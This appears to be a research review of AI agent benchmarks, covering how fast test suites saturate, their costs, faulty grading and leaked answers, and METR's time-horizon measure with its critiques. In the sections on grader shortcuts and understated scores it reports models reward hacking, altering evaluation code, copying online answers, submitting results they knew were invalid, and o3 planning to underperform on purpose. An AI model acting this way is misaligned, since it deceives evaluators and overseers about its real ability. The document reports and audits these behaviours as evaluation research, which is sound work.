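The table lists these suites alongside earlier ones that have a dated score above half. The third column gives the latest possible dates, since another agent may have reached that score sooner. Because the suites had different starting scores, the fourth column gives the average time the odds of success took to triple (one step of the S-curve) between the first score and the later one.

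| Suite | Release and first score | Above half by | Odds tripled every | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | July 2023, 14% | January 2025 (58%) | 9 months | 74% by mid-2026 |
| OSWorld | April 2024, 12% | September 2025 (61%) | 8 months | 90% in August 2026 |
| τ-bench, airline | June 2024, 35% | August 2025 (54%) | 20 months | τ²-bench followed in June 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024, 33% | February 2025 (64%) | 5 months | OpenAI dropped it in February 2026 |
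| Terminal-Bench 1.0 | May 2025 | June 2025 (52%) | – | Version 2.0 replaced it in November 2025 |
| τ²-bench, telecom | June 2025, 49% | August 2025 (97%) | under 1 month | Saturated in August 2025 |
| SWE-bench Pro | September 2025, 23% | March 2026 (58%) | 4 months | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in 2026 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | November 2025 | Late 2025 (65%) | – | Repaired in May 2026, later archived |
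| MirrorCode | June 2026, 56% | At launch | – | Largest programs unsolved at launch |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | August 2026, 30% | September 2026 (65%) | under 1 month | Still in use |

Agents took about a year and a half to pass half the tasks on WebArena and OSWorld, but six months or less on every suite in the table from 2025 and 2026. Some of the difference arises because designers chose tasks on which agents start with higher scores. An agent that starts at 3% needs four steps of improvement to pass half the tasks, while one that starts at 34%, the best score on Terminal-Bench 3.0 at launch, needs only one. Designers have good reason to avoid starting scores near zero because of the floor effect.

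The odds have also tended to rise faster on newer suites (fourth column), which suggests that starting difficulty is not the whole explanation. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the two fastest rises each come from a single new model released soon after the suite. For SWE-bench Pro, starting from the 41.8% that GPT-5 scored in another setup would give ten months instead of four. The table also leaves out recent suites on which no agent has clearly passed half, such as Vending-Bench 2, and this makes the newer suites look shorter-lived as a group. Suites probably do saturate faster than in 2023, but ten suites in such different fields can't establish by how much.

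Designers have also begun to replace suites well before they saturate. In October 2026 Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published *FrontierCode 2.0*, whose reference solutions have 89% more lines of code than those of version 1.1. The best score on version 1.1 was only 54.6%. Six models had scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on it, and their scores on the new version ranged more widely, from 23.9% to 45.5%. The age at which a suite is replaced is therefore becoming a less reliable measure of how fast agents improve.

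### What a harder suite costs

Building harder task suites takes a lot of expert time. TheAgentCompany took about 3,000 hours of work. More than 100 people wrote or reviewed tasks for Terminal-Bench 3.0. According to the Terminal-Bench team, a model judge and two levels of human reviewers review each proposal, and the finished task must then pass automatic checks and trial runs, including some in which an agent tries to cheat.

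Human baselines become expensive as tasks get longer. Lee notes that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Timing three people on each of ten such tasks would cost at least $240,000, and some of them would probably not finish. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs for a month. MirrorCode uses estimates instead, so the human time for gotree could be anywhere from 2 to 17 weeks.

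Task suites also need upkeep after release. Of the 28 tasks that the Terminal-Bench team repaired in May 2026, nine had broken because outside software or websites had changed since the release. Eight more had limits so tight that at least one valid approach could not finish reliably. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose by 12.1% after the repairs, more than many new models gain over their predecessors. The team now numbers its versions so that users can tell whether a change requires rerunning all the agents, regrading old runs or doing nothing.

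Running agents on benchmarks has become more expensive. In 2024, one τ-bench retail task cost Yao and colleagues $0.61, including the simulated customer, or about $70 for all 115 tasks. A year later, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reported a cost of $180 for 50 airline tasks with Claude Opus 4.1. MirrorCode's leaderboard requires 90 attempts per model, which would cost more than $22,000 if each attempt cost as much as the gotree run. A single attempt at one of the largest programs cost Epoch AI $2,600 and took 19 days. The leaderboard now stops attempts after seven days.

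Few academic groups can pay such sums to test every new model. The Terminal-Bench leaderboard receives grants from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers whose models it ranks.

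## Faulty scoring, leaked answers and uncounted costs, 2024–2026

Paying for more attempts can raise an agent's score without any improvement in the model, but leaderboards rarely reported running costs. Audits since 2024 have found lenient graders, answers that agents could look up, and tasks that no agent could solve. Some of these faults raised scores by more than 30 percentage points, while others lowered them by almost 20.

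### Simple agents that matched complex ones

In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues retested three leading agents (Reflexion, LDB and LATS) on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The agents run the model's code on the example tests that come with each problem. If the code fails, they debug it, have the model reflect on the error, or explore other solutions.

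Kapoor and colleagues compared complex agents, including Reflexion, LDB and LATS, with much simpler ones. One simple agent asked the model again after a failure, up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the best complex agent. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than this simple agent, and LATS cost over 50 times more. The higher scores that developers had credited to debugging and reflection may therefore have come from repeated attempts. The researchers left open whether such methods help on harder tasks, such as those in SWE-bench.

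Kapoor and Stroebl then led the work on the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), which tests many models under the same conditions and lists each score next to its cost. Its 2025 paper covers 21,730 runs of nine models on nine suites, at a total cost of about $40,000. On eight of the nine suites, a cheaper agent scored at least as high as the most expensive one. Letting a model reason for longer failed to raise accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. HAL's website, which includes some newer models, has similar examples:

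| Suite | Cheaper agent | More expensive agent |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 74.5% for $178 | Claude Opus 4.1: 68.5% for $562 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 72.0% for $464 | Claude Opus 4.1: 68.0% for $1,351 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 62.2% for $68 | Claude Opus 4.1: 51.1% for $412 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | o4-mini: 9.2% for $2 | o3: 9.2% for $111 |

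The scaffolds differ in the last two rows, so the model isn't the only reason for the price gap there. Prices also change quickly (OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release), so HAL also records the number of tokens. The HAL team has stopped adding new models, so the leaderboard can't show whether the pattern holds for models from late 2026.

High costs make scores less certain too, because few teams can afford to repeat their tests. Running one agent once on eight HAL suites costs a median of about $800, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). A single pass through SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars, according to *EarlyEval* (2026). When Kapoor and colleagues ran published agents five times each, many published scores were higher than the best of the five runs.

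### Answers that developers or agents could already see

A developer who can see every task in a suite can tune an agent to those tasks. The usual protection is a held-out set of tasks that developers can't see while they build the agent. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed 17 agent suites and found that only five had or planned a suitable held-out set. Seven had no held-out set and no stated plan to add one.

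WebArena was one of the suites without held-out tasks. Its top agent in mid-2024, STeP, scored 35.8%, more than ten points ahead of the next best. STeP's developers had written fixed procedures for the kinds of task in the suite. To open a user's profile on the forum, for example, STeP added a set ending to the site's address, a method that would fail if the site changed its address format. Such procedures were reasonable for the developers' aim of combining procedures for tasks known in advance, but they made the score poor evidence of how STeP would do on an unfamiliar website.

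Agents with internet access can also find the answers online. The HAL team used language models to search its records and found eight cases in which an agent working on AssistantBench, a suite of web research tasks, came across the stored answer. NIST, the US standards agency, checked its own runs of Cybench, a suite of 40 cybersecurity tasks, and found that GPT-5 had used an online solution three times and o3 once. NIST estimates that such lookups led to success in at least 0.3% of its Cybench runs. For SWE-bench Verified, where agents looked up newer versions of the code, the figure is at least 0.1%.

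These rates are too low to affect a score much, but other cases were worse. NIST also cites a test in which blocking a website that hosted many benchmarks lowered a model's performance by about 15%. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. About a quarter of its correct answers were copies of the original fixes. Without them its score would be about 61%, although it might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

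### An audit of ten suites

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, wrote a three-part checklist for benchmark designers. The first part, task validity, is about whether an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The second, outcome validity, is about whether the grader passes all successful work and nothing else. The third covers reporting, including statistical uncertainty and known flaws. The researchers drew on 17 widely used benchmarks to write the checklist, then applied it to ten. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten in reporting.

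τ-bench is a well-known example of faulty scoring. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. That agent would score 6% on the retail tasks and 38% on the airline tasks, where an agent running on GPT-4o scored 35%.

Because of this flaw, an airline score below 38% is no evidence of skill, and few leaderboard readers would have known that. The flaw doesn't mean that GPT-4o's score was 38 points too high, since GPT-4o must have failed some tasks that it could have passed by doing nothing.

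The audit also measured errors in other suites:

| Suite | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Test inputs varied too little | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Lenient text matching and an unchecked model judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (paid software jobs) | Agents could alter the tests | 100% possible with no task solved |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after release | 28 points too low |

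The KernelBench figure comes from rechecking code from one earlier project, so other agents' scores may have been off by more or less. The OSWorld figure is best read as an upper limit, because the changes broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks (28%), and an agent would lose 28 points only if it could have solved all 13. Over the full suite of 369 tasks, the same fault lowers a score by at most 3.5 points.

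Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. Its grader had counted some attack commands as successful even if they never ran, which raised scores by 32.5 points. Some later benchmark designers have adopted the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies the checklist's three parts to a new set of research tasks and names the lack of a human baseline as the main gap.

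### Shortcuts that satisfy the grader

An agent is reward hacking when it satisfies the grader without doing the task, for example by copying a leaked answer or exploiting a weakness in the scoring. In June 2025 METR reported that recent frontier models were doing this, and that some had altered the evaluation code. According to R&D World, the models included o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On certain tasks in RE-Bench, METR's suite of machine-learning research problems, every run involved reward hacking. The models could see the scoring code in those tasks, which probably made shortcuts much easier to find.

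Later audits looked for flaws before agents could exploit them. Wang and colleagues built a program that searches a suite for flaws and then tries to exploit them. It found 219 flaws in ten popular suites and could get near-perfect scores on nine of the suites without solving a single task. Repeated rounds of attack and repair on four suites cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly all to under 10%, and WebArena and OSWorld had no exploitable tasks left after three rounds.

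*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that three frontier models, told to look for shortcuts in 1,860 command-line tasks, found them in 409 (22%).

Both results concern what an agent could do if it tried to cheat. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tests how often agents cheat without being asked to, using artificial machine-learning tasks with deliberately planted, optional shortcuts. Seven frontier agents took the shortcuts in 57.1% of runs and often submitted results that they had recognized as invalid. A prompt that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. An ordinary suite is unlikely to offer such easy shortcuts in every task, so 57.1% is not an estimate of the share of published successes that are false. NIST's figures of 0.1% and 0.3% are not estimates of that share either, because they are lower bounds from two suites and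 cover only some kinds of shortcut.

Benchmark designers have started to inspect runs as well as results. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* announces that a model will review every passing run, and that developers can challenge its findings. People can break the rules too, sometimes by accident. In September 2025, Terminal-Bench found that an apparent top entry had used different time limits from everyone else. It attributed the difference to a misunderstanding.

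*OWE-Bench* (2026), a suite of long engineering tasks, has a stricter audit. Models review every run for cheating, and people check each suspected case. An attempt to cheat counts even if the agent later undid it or a safeguard blocked it, but only if the agent's actions make its purpose clear. The auditors don't require the model to state its intent in its written reasoning, because models differ greatly in how much of that reasoning they reveal.

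### Scores that understate ability

τ-bench's airline tasks also contain faults that lower scores. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, studied the runs of 13 models and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the stored answer contradicted the airline's rules. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had database or grading errors. The share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts averaged 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks. These two averages imply a score of only 1.6% on the flawed tasks, so half the suite contributed almost nothing except failures.

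The researchers began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so they were more likely to find faults that lower scores than faults that raise them. Still, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports that another team had already found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks.

Weak scaffolding and faulty grading together cut Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench by more than half. HAL first reported 42% with CORE-Agent, the standard scaffold. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the score rose to 78% with Claude Code, then to 95% after the HAL team accepted eight answers that the grader had wrongly rejected and removed one task whose data was no longer online. The grading faults had gone unnoticed partly because the best agents solved only about 20% of the tasks when the suite was new, so few got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form.

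A scaffold can lower some models' scores more than others'. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, compares a scaffold that has only a command line with OpenAI's scaffold, Codex. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% with the command line and 54.7% in Codex. The smallest version, GPT-5.4 nano, gained much more, rising from 37.4% to 52.1%.

But a developer's own scaffold isn't always better. In February 2026, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* reported that neither product outperformed METR's default scaffolds in time-horizon measurements of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

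Agents also fail because of problems in the test environment. On three suites, the HAL team found that agents had met at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in about 40% of failed tasks. These obstacles may not have caused every one of those failures, since agents can recover from many of them. Low limits on time or text also cause failures. Kirgis and colleagues cite cybersecurity tests in which each tenfold increase in the tokens agents used improved performance by about the same amount. An agent that stops at a low limit may therefore score far lower than it could with a higher one.

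Models may also refuse a task, which graders count as a failure, or deliberately perform below their ability. In one test, o3's reasoning included a plan to answer physics questions wrongly to avoid an expected penalty for doing too well.

### What corrections change

Whether a fault affects rankings depends on whether it affects all agents equally. Suppose that no agent can pass a share b of the tasks, and every agent passes a share f whatever it does. An agent that solves a share p of the remaining tasks then gets

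score = f + (1 − b − f) × p.

With b at 30% and f at 10%, an agent that solves 20% of the sound tasks scores 22%, and one that solves 70% scores 52%. The agents are ranked correctly, but the true gap of 50 points shrinks to 30. Such faults misstate how capable each agent is and make progress look slower than it is.

Faults that affect agents unequally can also change their ranking. With the CORE-Agent scaffold, Claude Opus 4.1 beat the newer Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench by 51% to 42%. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 scored 78%, while Opus 4.1 did almost ten points worse than it had with CORE-Agent. The leaderboard had thus ranked Opus 4.5 lower, although it led by about 27 points when each model used its better scaffold. Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that incomplete tests had put 24% of the top 50 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in the wrong position. The tests passed incorrect repairs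 on only about 5% of the tasks, but the entries' scores were close enough for small errors to reorder them.

The effect on trends is harder to establish because none of these audits rescored a long series of models on a corrected suite. Faulty grading can hide more of a strong model's ability than a weaker one's, as it did on CORE-Bench, and this makes recent progress look too slow. Shortcuts probably make it look too fast. NIST describes a study in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made common benchmark tasks impossible to solve honestly, and more capable models generally cheated more often. Neither effect seems large enough to explain the biggest gains, such as the 45-point gain from GPT-4 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6 in the same software-repair scaffold. Smaller differences and the exact speed of improvement are much less certain.

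Even when scored correctly, an agent's success rate can rise faster than its reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tested 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on GAIA and the corrected τ-bench tasks. It measured whether they got the same result on repeated runs, handled reworded instructions and tool errors, and accurately estimated how likely they were to be right. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

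## Measuring agents by the length of the tasks they finish, March 2025

Success rates on a single test suite track progress poorly over many years, because the suite is too hard for early models or too easy for recent ones. In March 2025 METR proposed a measure that covers the whole range, the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people on 170 tasks, most of them in software, and tested 13 models from 2019 to 2025 on the same tasks. They found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

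David Rein, one of the researchers, explained some of the reasoning in an AXRP interview, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Models could answer math olympiad questions that very few people can solve, but still failed at ordinary chores. Most tests missed this weakness because they measured how much expertise a question requires. Rein thinks of task length as a rough stand-in for the number of actions a task takes, and the agents of 2023 had failed at long chains of actions.

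### Tasks from one second to thirty hours

The tasks came from three suites, and METR now calls the combination TH1.

| Suite | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the file most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Write a script that converts data files, working out the rules from examples (56 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Repair a language model with scrambled embeddings |

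SWAA stands for Software Atomic Actions. In the password question, the choices are credentials.txt, installation_notes.txt, main.py and launcher_win.exe. Other questions ask for one missing word of code or the right team to handle an alert. METR wrote SWAA because even the easiest HCAST tasks take people about a minute, which was too long for GPT-2 and GPT-3. The writers didn't run any models on the questions while writing them, so they couldn't favor any model. They later dropped five questions that more than one person had failed.

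HCAST, short for Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks, covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Its easiest tasks include looking up a fact on Wikipedia. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to write code for graphics chips that speeds up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

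RE-Bench contains open-ended research problems in machine learning. In the example in the table, a language model's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model) are in the wrong order. The agent has to recover as much of the model's original performance as it can by analyzing or retraining the model.

A program grades every task. The tasks are self-contained and require little knowledge of a larger project, and METR confirmed that a person could complete each one from the instructions. The suite has few tasks longer than SWAA's longest but shorter than HCAST's typical ones, which take more than four minutes, so it measures horizons in that range poorly.

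### How long a task takes a person

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. On HCAST, METR's contractors worked in the same computer environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid bonuses for finishing a task and for being faster than others. For SWAA, METR's own staff answered the questions in a web app that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer, because the usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds, which is more than some of these questions take.

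RE-Bench problems have no natural end because a result can always be improved, so the researchers counted each one as an eight-hour task. An agent succeeded if it matched the average score of people who had worked on the problem for seven to nine hours.

For the other tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps the few people who take far longer than the rest from dominating the result. An ordinary average would make the times about 25% longer, according to a later METR post by Kwa (2026). The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 HCAST tasks themselves.

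Kwa and colleagues left out failed attempts partly because METR's payments encouraged contractors to guess or give up early and move on to a task that paid better. The effect shows in the contractors' own 50% time horizon, calculated as if they were a model. It was only about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low. It still means that on the longest tasks, often more than half of the attempts failed, so the lengths of those tasks are the least certain.

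### From agent runs to a time horizon

Each agent attempted each task about eight times. Most models ran in the same simple scaffold, with a command line and Python. OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview used a slightly different one because they struggled to use tools. GPT-2 could not take in enough text to run in the scaffold, so the researchers gave it zero on every task outside SWAA. GPT-3, a much stronger model, also scored zero on those tasks.

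Some tasks are variations of each other, such as crosswords of different sizes, and an agent that can do one can often do the others. Each task in a family of n such tasks has a weight of 1/√n, which keeps the family from counting too much. A family of four then counts twice as much as a single task, instead of four times as much.

The next step is to fit a curve to each model's successes and failures:

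P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. This is the same S-shaped curve that describes saturation, with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. The fitted values of h and β are those that best match the model's results.

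Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so β(log₂ h − log₂ t) has to equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31. The task must therefore be 2.31 halvings shorter than an hour, and 60 / 2^2.31 is about 12 minutes. This is the model's 80% time horizon. The same curve gives its chances at other lengths:

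| Human time | 4 min | 12 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 91% | 80% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% | 14% |

The method only works if human time is a good guide to what agents find difficult. On average it is, as the logarithm of human time explains about 83% of the variation in the models' average success rates. But tasks of the same length can differ a lot in difficulty, and models tend to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same ones. The relationship is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time.

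### From time horizons to a doubling time

A second fit turns the separate horizons into a trend. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and drew the best straight line:

log₂ h = a + b × (release date in years)

Because the logarithm has base 2, the slope b is the number of doublings per year, and 1/b is the doubling time in years. The line fitted to the models from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a doubling time of 212 days, or about 1.7 doublings a year. At that rate, horizons more than triple every year.

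The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 171 to 249 days. The researchers calculated it from 10,000 random samples of task families, tasks and runs. The horizon of any single model is much less certain, typically by a factor of about two in each direction. Most of that error is shared across models. If the tasks in the suite are too easy, for example, every horizon comes out too long, which moves the trend line up without changing its slope much.

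The table shows nine of the models. The success rates come from a later version of the paper, and the rates listed for GPT-3 are from the closest model still available.

| Model | Released | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 40% | – | – | a few seconds at most |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 65% | 0% | 0% | under a minute |
| GPT-4 (second version) | November 2023 | 97% | 30% | 2% | 9 min |
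| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 98% | 25% | 0% | 6 min |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 98% | 30% | 0% | 9 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 100% | 38% | 5% | 18 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 2024 | 99% | 46% | 11% | 29 min |
| o1 | December 2024 | 100% | 54% | 7% | 39 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 100% | 58% | 4% | 59 min |

Measuring this trend required more than one task suite, because SWAA can distinguish GPT-2 from GPT-3 but was saturated by the end of 2023, while GPT-3 scored zero on HCAST. The paper's abstract gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon as "around 50 minutes", and the more detailed results give 59 minutes.

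The estimate of GPT-2's horizon is very imprecise. Kwa has written that it could be 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds, and that the slope would be similar either way. By a rough calculation, a line through only GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, six years apart, would have a doubling time of about 171 days if GPT-2's horizon were 0.5 seconds and 215 days if it were 3 seconds. This sixfold difference in the horizon changes the doubling time by about a fifth, and it would change the fit to all the models by less.

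At 80% reliability, horizons are roughly five times shorter, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest 80% horizon, at around 15 minutes. The 80% horizon doubled every 213 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50% horizon. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both horizons are read from the same two-parameter curve. Improvement on very long tasks flattens a model's curve, which can lower its 80% horizon even if it does no worse on short tasks.

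Growth in task length may have sped up in 2024. The trend fitted to models from that year alone has a doubling time of 104 days, and o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lie above the long-run trend line. With so few models, Kwa and colleagues could not rule out chance. METR (2026) and Kinniment and colleagues have since published new estimates from suites with more long tasks.

To see what had changed, the researchers classified the failures in 31 runs by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 runs by o1. GPT-4 got stuck repeating a failed action in 12 runs, and o1 in only two. But o1 gave up early or submitted unchecked work in 16 runs, compared with eight for GPT-4, perhaps because the tasks it still failed were harder.

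More than 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth as much as paying an engineer $143.61 an hour to do the same task. Those runs could have cost far more and still been cheaper than the engineer.

### Do the results carry over to messier work?

Real work is often less tidy than a task with clear instructions and an automatic grader. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment, mistakes that can't be undone, and no way to check an answer before submitting it. They scored each HCAST and RE-Bench task by how many of these it had.

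Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict, with success rates falling by roughly 8% per point of messiness score. But on tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points from early 2023 to 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half. This suggests that the trend holds for moderately messy work, but the study didn't test very messy work. The average task scored 3.2 points and none scored above 8, while the researchers would give writing a good research paper between 9 and 15.

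A task that is messy for a person may not be messy for an agent. In one HCAST task, the agent has to find a fact in a folder of documents. When METR replaced the folder and file names with meaningless ones, people took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned the "AR report", so o1 often searched for those words, found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. The new question didn't name the report, and o1 searched more broadly.

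A second check used SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI's reviewers had estimated how long each repair would take. Horizons on those tasks doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 104 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The estimates for easy repairs are probably too low. METR had contractors try four repairs from the "under 15 minutes" category, and the repairs took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The reviewers had assumed an engineer who already knew the code, and learning the code takes up a larger share of the time on a short repair.

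This error affects weak models most, since they mainly solve easy tasks. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks but 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, while o1's horizons were 39 and 51 minutes, respectively. Understating the early horizons makes the trend look steeper. The SWE-bench data therefore support exponential growth, but not the 70-day doubling time.

The third check showed that a horizon depends on whose working time is used to measure the tasks. METR took five recent issues from its own code, split one in two, and gave them to three models and to contractors. The people who maintained the code then scored the solutions as they would a colleague's work. One issue was a plotting program that crashed because it could not find a file. A maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes, and a contractor needed 81. Across the issues both groups tried, contractors took 5 to 18 times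 as long as maintainers.

Three of the issues took a maintainer five minutes each, and two took 20 minutes. With a horizon of 39 minutes and a β of 0.6, o1 should succeed about 86% of the time on the five-minute issues and 64% on the 20-minute issues. It did well on two of the five-minute issues but scored zero in all eight attempts at the third, and zero on both 20-minute issues. Contractors took 69 to 113 minutes on these issues, and o1 should succeed at some tasks of that length and fail at others.

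Six tasks are too few to prove much, but they suggest that a time horizon is closer to the time a capable newcomer would need than to the time needed by someone who knows the project. If newcomers generally took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 59 minutes would correspond to between 3 and 12 minutes of a maintainer's time.

Kwa and colleagues also repeated the analysis with other weights, scoring rules and curves. Some choices changed the horizons considerably. Giving partial credit, for example, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon to nearly two hours. The doubling time was more stable, and in ErnestScribbler's later reanalysis it changed by less than 10% in every variation. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) published the study at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

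### Extending the trend to a month of work

The researchers also estimated when agents would reach a horizon of one working month, which they count as 167 hours. Growing from 59 minutes to 167 hours takes about 7.4 doublings, which at 212 days each would take a little over four years, until mid-2029. The paper's own range, which allows for uncertainty in the trend, is late 2028 to early 2031.

Errors in the horizons themselves have a limited effect on this date. If METR's figures were ten times too high, agents would need 3.3 more doublings, a delay of about two years. The pace of growth matters more. According to METR's short summary of the paper, also titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using only data from 2024 and 2025 brings the date forward by about 2.5 years.

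The forecast assumes that growth stays exponential. An exponential curve fits the data from 2019 to 2025 much better than a straight line, but a curve that later levels off can look the same at the start. Growth could also speed up, and six years of data from 13 models aren't enough to tell which will happen.

It also assumes that the estimated lengths of the longest tasks are accurate. Most of these tasks have no timed human attempts. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that a consistent error in the estimates would distort any apparent acceleration in 2025.

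A month-long task may also differ in kind from the tasks in the suite. The longest task in the suite takes about 30 hours, and a person can do each one alone. Most projects that take people months involve working with others. No task in the suite includes a manager who gives feedback during the work, so it is unclear how much supervision an agent with a one-month horizon would need. Even if the forecast came true, agents would still fail half of month-long tasks.

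### Common misreadings

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take humans, not how long the agent runs. Agents are usually faster, in part because they can often write a piece of code in one go and have to look up less. An agent can't reach a long horizon by doing many short tasks. METR gives the example of a thousand one-hour math problems, which count as a one-hour task done a thousand times because a thousand people could each solve one.

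Agents also fail some tasks shorter than their horizon, which is sometimes mistaken for a limit below which they always succeed. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* at one point refers to "the longest task that the model can complete", although the same page later defines the horizon correctly. In the worked example, the agent with a one-hour horizon fails about a third of 30-minute tasks and completes about a third of two-hour tasks. For work that needs a success rate of 98% or more, it would be useful only on tasks far shorter than an hour.

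METR doesn't publish horizons at such high success rates because its suites can't measure them. Kwa estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, almost none of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could reach 99% at any length, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

People also treat individual time-horizon estimates as more precise than they are. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

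An eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do a day's work in every job. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons differ widely between fields. In a follow-up study, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for its software tasks. Even within software, doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work that an agent can take over. The agent may need help half as often, but its remaining mistakes will probably be more complicated and take a person longer to fix.

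## Objections to the time horizon as a measure, 2025–2026

METR's time-horizon chart soon reached people far outside AI research. According to Nguyen and Fithian, it helped build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders. Critics objected that people were relying on the chart more than the evidence justified. Most of their objections cast more doubt on the horizon estimated for any particular model than on the finding that horizons have grown fast.

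### Rough human times

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the human completion times behind METR's time-horizon chart are too long, which makes agents look more capable than they are. METR's first study had 286 successful timings for its 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task, and many came from the same contractors. METR found its contractors mainly through its staff's professional contacts and paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so slow workers could earn more. It also paid bonuses, but the speed bonus went only to the fastest person on each task. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

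METR's own analysis confirms that its task times are rough. METR (2026) estimates that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' guesses within a factor of four. METR relies on guesses most for long tasks. In TH1.1, the enlarged task suite of January 2026, it had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

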